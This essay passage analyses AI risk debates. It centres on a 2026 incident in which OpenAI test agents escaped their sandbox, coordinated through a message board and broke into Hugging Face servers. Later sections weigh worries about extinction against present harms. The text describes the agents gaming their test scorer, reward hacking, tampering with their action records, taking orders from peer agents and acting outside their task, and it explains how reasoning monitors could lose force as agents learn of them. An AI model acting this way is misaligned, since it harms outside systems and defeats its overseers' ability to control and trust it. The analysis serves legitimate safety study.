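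Their case is weakest on political feasibility, a problem they acknowledge. Resilience requires a government to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, and they say the US government is bad at this. Restricting a handful of companies is much easier, because the president can sometimes do it alone. They want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking. If that doesn't happen, officials may have to choose between a restriction they can impose next month and a resilience programme that nobody will carry out.

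## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems

Narayanan and Kapoor's safety policy depends on companies limiting what an AI system can reach and do. OpenAI's limits failed in July 2026, when the company was testing how well its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, could break into computer programs. Hundreds of the agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

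None of these agents was close to superintelligent, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Some people therefore see the attack as a security failure that ordinary engineering can fix, while others see it as an early case of what Bostrom warned about.

### How the attack happened

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problems began during training, two months earlier. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but on 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note asking the others for it. On 26 May an agent accessed the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who later led the security response didn't realise how much the agents were communicating.

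On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service until it stopped working. OpenAI's security team closed one of the routes the agents had used to gain extra access and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The company then restarted its tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden code. Some are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the code. Agents that got stuck asked others for help, and soon they were working together on ways to cheat. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet. The next day, the agents used stolen access and previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 12 July, they had reached several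 of its computer clusters and some private data.

Hugging Face found the agents before OpenAI did. It relied heavily on its own AI-based defences, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. It shut the agents out on 13 July and told the public on 16 July. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who was responsible, according to FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

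Meanwhile the agents had taken full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. A security alert on 19 July started an investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents using the internet without permission.

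### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate, and they spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

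METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right code for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also check how they had got the code. They hoped to find clues about this scorer on Hugging Face's servers.

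In fact, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have submitted their codes on the first day and passed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
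| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. The counts are rough because the investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they had AI agents sort it and didn't have time to check the results carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge that it may have misled them. They also had no access to the research model. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

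The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One explained why it would go ahead anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Among the others, one asked whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and another vetoed this as social engineering. The investigators found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

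### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

Agents now run in more isolated environments. OpenAI requires automatic monitoring of an agent's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

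OpenAI checked how some of these measures would have worked in July and found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though the company chose these monitors after studying the attack, so it knew what they had to catch. When OpenAI gave the agents the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more.

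Making each agent a hundred times less likely to attack an outside system may not be enough, because OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If, to use invented figures, 20,000 agents each had a 5% chance of attacking a system they shouldn't touch, we would expect 1,000 of them to do it. Cutting the chance to 0.05% would still leave 10, and a single agent started the main message board in July. Safeguards therefore also have to stop one agent's discovery from spreading to the others.

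### The case for an engineering failure

Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the attack a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would prefer accounts of it to read like an NTSB crash report. The crash in Tempe is a good comparison because Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic brakes and wasn't watching its operator, and OpenAI ran a dangerous test without the monitors and other safeguards it already used elsewhere. The security specialists at IANS, in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), also stress missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance.

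Lawfare adds that OpenAI has an interest in people attributing the escape to the models' capability, which makes the company look impressive, rather than to a badly built test environment, which makes it look negligent. The August account admits to missed warnings and missing safeguards but also describes the models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative".

The design of the test provides strong evidence for the engineering view. Before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So the chance that a given unsolved task came up there, compared with any other task, was

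(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times as high.

Checking the test for unsolvable tasks and removing them would therefore probably have eliminated much of the pressure to cheat. This wouldn't have required any theory of superintelligence.

But a broken task doesn't explain why an agent would break into another company instead of giving up. OpenAI found part of the explanation in the research model's training. One training run rewarded agents for searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and they did so increasingly during the run. This is reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues had described ten years earlier using the example of a cleaning robot. This finding supports the engineering view, since developers can look for such rewards and remove them. It also fits what someone who fears a superintelligence would expect, because it shows how easily a company can train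 a system to pursue something its designers didn't want.

According to CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's findings, the company blamed poor alignment as much as poor security. This seems right, since better isolation would have contained the agents and better alignment would have kept them from trying to get out.

### The case for an early loss of control

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, also calls it a colossal failure of supervision, but one that came "on top of the misalignment and infrastructure failures". If the agents' willingness to attack is the deeper problem, stronger isolation may only work until more capable agents find a way through it.

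Instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim that agents with almost any goal have reason to seek resources, supports this view. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group later. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample had a general interest of this sort. Nobody had given them that aim, so in this respect they behaved much as Bostrom would expect.

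The incidents would be stronger evidence if the agents' task hadn't been hacking. An agent that is supposed to break into software, and is good at it, may break into the wrong software without having any general tendency to seek power. That explanation would be much harder to apply to an agent that took over a server while writing a poem. OpenAI describes one case slightly closer to that, in which an agent whose training task was to recreate a software package exploited an unknown flaw to reach the original, copied it and got a high reward.

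Other parts of Bostrom's theory fit the events less well. He expects agents to protect their survival and their present goals. But some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help the others. In one exchange, an agent accepted a risk that another had called "permadeath". The agents also picked up goals from each other easily. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

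A defender of Bostrom could reply that an agent with an impossible task loses little by ending its run, especially if hundreds of copies carry on, and that the theory applies more strongly to more capable agents. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory a less precise guide to agents like OpenAI's. Someone who had relied on it alone would probably have predicted that the agents would search for credentials, but not that they would readily take orders from strangers.

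The agents' attempts to falsify their records are relevant to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it no longer has to. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. They planned around how they expected to be judged, which shows some of the strategic awareness that El Louadi said was missing in 2025. But their expectations were wrong, and their target was the automatic scorer. METR's investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide anything from people.

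The agents also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which is why monitors that read it would have worked so well. The investigators don't know why the agents were so open, but one agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" If the others were open because they also doubted that their reasoning was logged, an agent that expects someone to read its reasoning might be less open. The monitors would then become less useful as agents learned more about them.

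The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because there is so much evidence and it is so strange. Venkatesh Rao describes views ranging from the birth of a machine civilisation to poorly isolated software and a careless test. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" treats agents as people and hides more important issues. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune (2026), likewise said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". None of this settles how dangerous the agents are, because an AI can be dangerous without malice, as Bostrom's paperclip maker example shows.

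### Whether the failure came early enough

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system with bad goals would fail at minor tasks, and that its owner would then redesign it or stop using it. The attack partly fits this argument. It happened during a test, OpenAI had never planned to release the main model, and the company withdrew that model and changed its safeguards.

But an early failure helps only if somebody notices it, understands it and acts. OpenAI's staff had seen the behaviour in May. In July the company repaired the damaged service without understanding what the agents had been using it for, and within days the agents were doing it again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. The failure also spread beyond the test, and another company had to deal with the intrusion.

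Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept some of this, conceding that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company develops and tests a model, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

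Kapoor and Narayanan still think the events support their "continuity hypothesis", which says that people will see dangerous behaviour while agents are far from able to do serious harm and are bad at covering their tracks, so society has time to react. That describes the Hugging Face attack fairly well. They also point to the fierce public reaction, and credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies.

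Later discoveries make the hypothesis harder to assess. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents that communicated through an old wiki site despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious programs. The METR report notes that other companies' agents had also used improvised message boards. It links to an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's cyber tests. According to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, once AI developers heard about the attack on Hugging Face, they quickly identified similar cases at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

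So agents had been doing such things for some time before anyone outside the companies knew, and sometimes before anyone inside them did. This is like the missed sepsis cases, which were found only when somebody looked for them. The known incidents are also the ones that agents hid badly, and a list of them would look much the same even if other agents were hiding theirs well. The continuity hypothesis would be safer to rely on if companies systematically searched their old records and told outsiders what they found.

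### Shared remedies and the dispute over pausing

Both sides can support such searches, as well as stricter isolation, monitoring that covers tests as well as products, and rules about who may stop a test. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of agents' misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether a particular stage of training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. OpenAI let METR and Redwood answer only some of these questions. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so its proposal allows for quicker, narrower ones first.

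Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that also covers agents built on freely available models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to another, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. A criminal therefore wouldn't need a leading company's model to build one. Because the researchers built the worm on purpose, it isn't evidence of what agents do when nobody asks them to attack.

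Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. So does the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models. A company that has to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to check its test environments, whether or not its managers believe in superintelligence.

People disagree more about where to spend additional money. Kapoor and Narayanan think it would do more good in control, which limits what agents can do whatever their goals, than in alignment. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack, though they accept that controlling more capable agents will take new research. Others doubt that control can keep up, because they expect agents to learn to hide their reasoning. They put more weight on giving agents goals that wouldn't lead them to attack. OpenAI has decided to work on both.

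People disagree most sharply about whether to pause, but their positions don't divide neatly by what they think of superintelligence. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus wants companies to slow down or pause until they have sorted out security and safety. Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for how AI companies run themselves to be a main way to "pace the frontier", a phrase they take from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They don't ask for a general halt.

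Asking when a pause should end is more useful than asking whether to pause. If poor security caused the attack, a company can resume training once it has isolated its test environments and its monitors work, which might take weeks. If the agents' goals are the main problem, it should wait for good evidence that the next model's goals won't lead it to break out, and nobody knows how long that would take. OpenAI set conditions of both kinds for its largest training run. It wanted to validate its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment, but it didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

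A pause by one company also does not stop other developers' models from improving. OpenAI expects many of those models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. People who mainly fear criminals might therefore prefer to spend the time repairing the software that hospitals and power companies use. Those who fear a system that nobody can control would still want the leading companies to wait, since these companies are the most likely to build it first.

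## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

The argument about slowing down reached a much wider public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives by racing towards superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Soon afterwards Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him.

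Some critics replied that AI won't become that powerful, a view Scott Alexander disputes at length in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Others objected that the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Floridi had made the same complaint about Bostrom's ideas years earlier.

### What the critics mean by distraction

Critics have different concerns. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, told CNN that talk of future autonomous machines draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination and the power of a few large companies, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*.

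The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is more concerned about money and influence. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that people who focus on the far future get outsized resources. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in *Prospect*, worries that governments that write rules for "a future fantasy" will give up on governing existing technology.

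Others say that talk of extinction helps AI companies. The 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The technology critic Paris Marx is similarly suspicious of the industry's warnings in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*.

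The claim that talk of extinction makes the public worry less about present harms needs different evidence from the claim that it takes up lawmakers' time. A parliament could devote nine of its ten days for AI bills to superintelligence while newspaper readers became more afraid of extinction but no less worried about biased software.

### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws public concern away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

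In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups only in topic.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If people have a limited capacity for worry, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen, and the table shows whether it did.

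| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

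A low *P* means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *P* values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by luck.

Only one of the seven changes is a fall, and it narrowly misses the threshold. That fall could be a sign of distraction, but it didn't reappear in June, when the sample was larger. A rough calculation from the June figures suggests that any real fall in perceived impact was smaller than about 0.2 points out of ten. Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

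Hoes doesn't seem to have hoped for this result. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but criticizes her for calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced it on X.

The experiments can't show much about years of exposure, since each participant read a few headlines once. They also compare people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave out another story, and that could reduce concern about bias even if the extinction story itself didn't. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with a fixed budget has to choose which to address. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement than in her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present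 problems.

Extinction also may not be a very effective subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the idea with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, someone who fears superintelligence and wants public support for regulation might do better to talk about present harms. However, their study came out before Coxon's posts, which did get people's attention.

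### Investment and research money

The effects on institutions are harder to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the complaint about them as a formal argument. According to this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems, and talk with these effects distracts people from present harms.

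For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there could be some distraction. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a side in the dispute.)

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it made investors want to spend money on AI and made other people worry about where AI was going. This is plausible, though some investors may also have found the warnings exciting.

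Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They think that when research on existential risk takes up so much of the alignment budget, researchers may neglect more immediate dangers, such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

The figure doesn't show where the money would have gone otherwise. Open Philanthropy also pays for global health programmes, so it might have bought mosquito nets. And some alignment research helps with present harms too, as work on reward hacking does. Let *M* be the money, *f* the fraction of it that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, and *u* the fraction that does as much good against present harms as a grant intended for them. Work on present harms then loses

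*M* × (*f* − *u*).

If *f* is 50% and *u* is 10%, the loss on $336 million is about $134 million. If *f* is 5% and *u* is still 10%, work on present harms gains about $17 million. These values of *f* and *u* are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that organisations working on AI ethics continued to get funding as talk of existential risk grew. This makes it unlikely that concern about existential risk diverted most of their money, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss. If an organisation's income rises from £1 million to £1.2 million but would otherwise have risen to £1.5 million, it has lost £300,000. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, but it too might have grown more without the talk of existential risk.

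### Laws and summits

The best evidence that talk of extinction draws political attention away from present harms is probably the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk but think one should expect this at an international meeting, much as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss. The comparison doesn't quite work, because biased software and online manipulation also cross borders.

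That emphasis didn't last. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias.

The renaming looks like a clear case of a government dropping a present harm, but not obviously in favor of extinction. The government stressed cyberattacks, weapons and crime, including fraud and images of child abuse, and some of these are present harms too. This fits Gebru's complaint about treating AI as a national security issue better than the one about superintelligence. In Paris, economic growth drew attention away from both bias and extinction.

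American legislators have mostly worked on both kinds of harm. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, objecting in part that it overlooked smaller, specialised models. In autumn 2025 he signed a narrower law on the largest models and, within weeks, one on companion chatbots. President Biden's executive order on AI had also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

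Loi and colleagues describe a more indirect influence. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that the foundation's money bought access, but weaker evidence that the access drew attention away from other issues, because only one of the Senate's nine forums on AI was about alignment and doomsday scenarios, and others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

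There is little sign that laws about powerful future models have replaced laws about present harms. Legislators have limited time, though, and a bill that takes a year to negotiate may delay another. Haste can also be a problem. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru complains that politicians react to companies' press releases without consulting independent mathematicians. She says the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps getting shorter, and that this leads to badly written laws.

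Warnings of extinction can also help people who care about other problems. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* says that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people whom AI harms today. One of its examples is data centres' water use, estimated at 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized centre. But Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* predicted in September 2026 that researchers' warnings could well lead to pauses in building data centres. If that happened, other people's fear of extinction would have helped a campaigner who wanted to save water.

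### Whether the warnings help AI companies

Seymour thinks Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and that the belief is useful to their industry because it gives conscientious people a reason to build dangerous systems before somebody worse does. Such fears were part of the reason OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind.

Loi and colleagues add that distant risks cost companies nothing, because profits are safe if a superintelligence turns out to be controllable, and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't. Meanwhile, they argue, a company can present itself as responsible by paying for safety research and avoid answering for harms it is causing now.

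*It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that if the warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure. Politicians used them to call for hearings and pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify selling shares to the public. The article says speaking out can help the whistleblowers' careers, but this doesn't make them wrong.

A slowdown might still suit the largest companies if they set the terms. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker says that calls to slow down are partly about who gets to set the pace for everyone else. She objects to any company that says it alone is responsible enough to continue development while everyone else stops.

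One way to judge whether a warning helps companies is by the rule proposed with it. A promise to stop before building a superintelligence costs a company nothing this year, while the liability that Kapoor and Narayanan want could be expensive the next time the company's agents break into somebody's servers. OpenAI and Meta opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed, which would have imposed duties on developers fairly soon, as one would expect if companies are comfortable with talk of catastrophe but don't want binding rules about it.

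ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* compares the AI industry with tobacco companies, which tried to weaken public health measures. Swoboda and colleagues use tobacco to make the opposite point, that executives usually play down the risks of their products. The history fits their point better, because cigarette makers spent decades casting doubt on evidence that smoking was dangerous and didn't publicize the danger to attract investors.

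The strongest version of the distraction claim seems to be the complaint about who gets heard. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Nature that letters from industry leaders set limits on who counts as an expert. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and charities also signed the best-known statement on extinction, and that executives already dominated policy debates because of their money and power. Both points are fair, but in September 2026 a junior researcher's posts set off a political scramble, although Gebru and others had been warning about present harms for years. The linguist Emily Bender complained in Prospect's article that journalists were building up some people as experts and leaving others out. Whatever their motives, people who work at AI companies have greatly influenced which dangers the public discusses.

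### Dismissing the danger can help companies too

Companies may gain from talk of extinction, but they can also gain when people dismiss it. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that existing problems with AI deserved people's full attention. Meta had plenty of reasons to avoid strict rules on advanced models. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday scenarios at Bletchley. Either man may be right, but his job is as good a reason for suspicion as Hubinger's.

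In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) criticises the journal *Nature* for attacking the motives of people who warn of extinction. He notes that when a warning threatens people's interests, they have a reason to discredit whoever gave it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and seven people died. Companies may exaggerate warnings that benefit them and ignore ones that would hurt them, so we can't tell from motives alone whether the danger is real.

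American left-wing magazines split over this in the autumn of 2026. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation, two days before Jacobin published Seymour's article. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* warned left-leaning critics that it was too easy to dismiss everything as an attempt to scare people. It compared the percentages to a late-night argument in a student dormitory, but took seriously the reports of systems that cheat and do things their makers didn't intend. Marcus thought that Coxon exaggerated how soon AI could do such damage, but found Coxon's account of the companies disconcerting and plausible.

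### Working on both

Several people have proposed that the two sides work together. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, and Price all recommend discussing both extinction and present harms. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2019 that early decisions about a technology can limit later ones. For example, if governments get used to letting AI companies investigate their own accidents, they may find it hard to demand outside investigators later, when the accidents are worse.

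Present harms might also contribute to a catastrophe directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) points out that research on existential risk usually assumes at least human-level AI, and looks for ways existing systems could make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could do so by weakening democracies, which then fail to cooperate and so can't deal with threats to everyone. They admit that this needs more evidence. If they are right, an audit of discriminatory software would also slightly reduce existential risk.

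Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, but they doubt that cooperation can work on the present terms. They argue that when one side multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm limited to people alive today, so any partnership would treat present harms as secondary.

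## How each side weighs present harm against a possible catastrophe

Loi and colleagues object to multiplying the chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. But people who fear superintelligence don't have to calculate the harm that way. The result depends heavily on whom they count and how much they think one grant can achieve.

### One grant and several funders

Suppose a foundation can afford one of two projects, each costing 10 units. Write a project's value as

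*N* + *s*·*L*,

where *N* is the benefit it brings even without superintelligence, *s* is the probability that superintelligence arrives while the work is still useful, and *L* is the extra benefit if it does. Project A makes hospital warning systems more reliable, with *N* = 12 and *L* = 20. Project B looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, with *N* = 2 and *L* = 200. (All these numbers are invented.)

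Project A is worth its cost even at *s* = 0. Project B is worth its cost only if *s* is above 4%, and it beats A when

2 + 200*s* > 12 + 20*s*, which means *s* > 10/180, or about 5.6%.

| Funder's view of superintelligence | *s* | Value of A | Value of B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0% | 12 | 2 | A |
| Very unlikely | 2% | 12.4 | 6 | A |
| Unlikely | 5% | 13 | 12 | A |
| A serious possibility | 10% | 14 | 22 | B |
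| As likely as not | 50% | 22 | 102 | B |

So assumptions about superintelligence affect A's priority but not its usefulness. A funder at 10% can agree with the critics that A does more good than it costs and still turn it down. With 20 units to spend, the same funder would pay for both.

A funder's *s* should be lower than her probability of superintelligence, because today's methods may be obsolete by the time it arrives. If she thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving, and today's methods have only a 25% chance of applying to it, her *s* is 5% and she should choose A. Thorstad's doubts about early safety work therefore matter even to people who expect superintelligence.

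The value of *L* matters just as much. If a funder multiplies both projects' *L* by a thousand to allow for future generations, the threshold falls from 5.6% to about 0.006%. Few people who take the question seriously would set *s* low enough to favour A, so people would mainly disagree about whether the multiplication is justified.

### Counting lives

Bostrom did this kind of multiplication in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. He considered this conservative, because it leaves out space settlement and minds running on computers. In a passage quoted by Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he considers reducing existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point". The expected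 gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. By this reckoning, a programme that saves 1,000 people is worth less than any project that cuts the risk by more than one part in ten trillion. Nobody could tell a cut that small from no cut at all.

Many people don't think that failing to create a future person is anything like letting a living one die. Suppose a funder therefore counts only the eight billion or so people alive now. A cut of *r* in the risk of extinction then matches the programme that saves 1,000 people when

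8 × 10⁹ × *r* = 1,000, which means *r* = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, or one in eight million.

This assumes that extinction would come while those people were still alive. The bar is now more than a million times higher but still low, so someone can give extinction a high priority without caring about future generations at all.

Whether a particular grant is worth funding is a separate question. Suppose the world spends £20 billion on AI safety and this lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. An average £1 million then lowers it by one in two million, which is worth 4,000 lives. If the £20 billion lowers the chance by only a hundredth of a point, £1 million is worth 40 lives, and a programme that saves 1,000 people for the same money is far better. These figures are invented too, and nobody has good ones to replace them.

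### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad argues that calculations like Bostrom's inflate the value of reducing existential risk. One of his objections concerns cumulative risk. For all 10¹⁶ people to live, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of that is

(1 − *r*)^10,000,000.

For this to reach even one in a hundred million, the size of the improvement Bostrom calls "mere", *r* has to be below about two in a million. So this seemingly tiny improvement requires humanity to be extraordinarily safe for a billion years. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe in this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level every century, humanity would have about one chance in 80 million of lasting even 10,000 years.

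Thorstad also objects that people forget about background risk, the danger that remains after a project has succeeded. If every later century also carried a risk of one in six, people who got through this one could expect only five more. At Bostrom's billion lives per century, that is five billion future lives, or 13 billion lives including the eight billion people alive now. The break-even cut then becomes one in 13 million, which is close to the figure for someone who ignores future people. So people have less reason to cite 10¹⁶ if they think the coming centuries will be dangerous.

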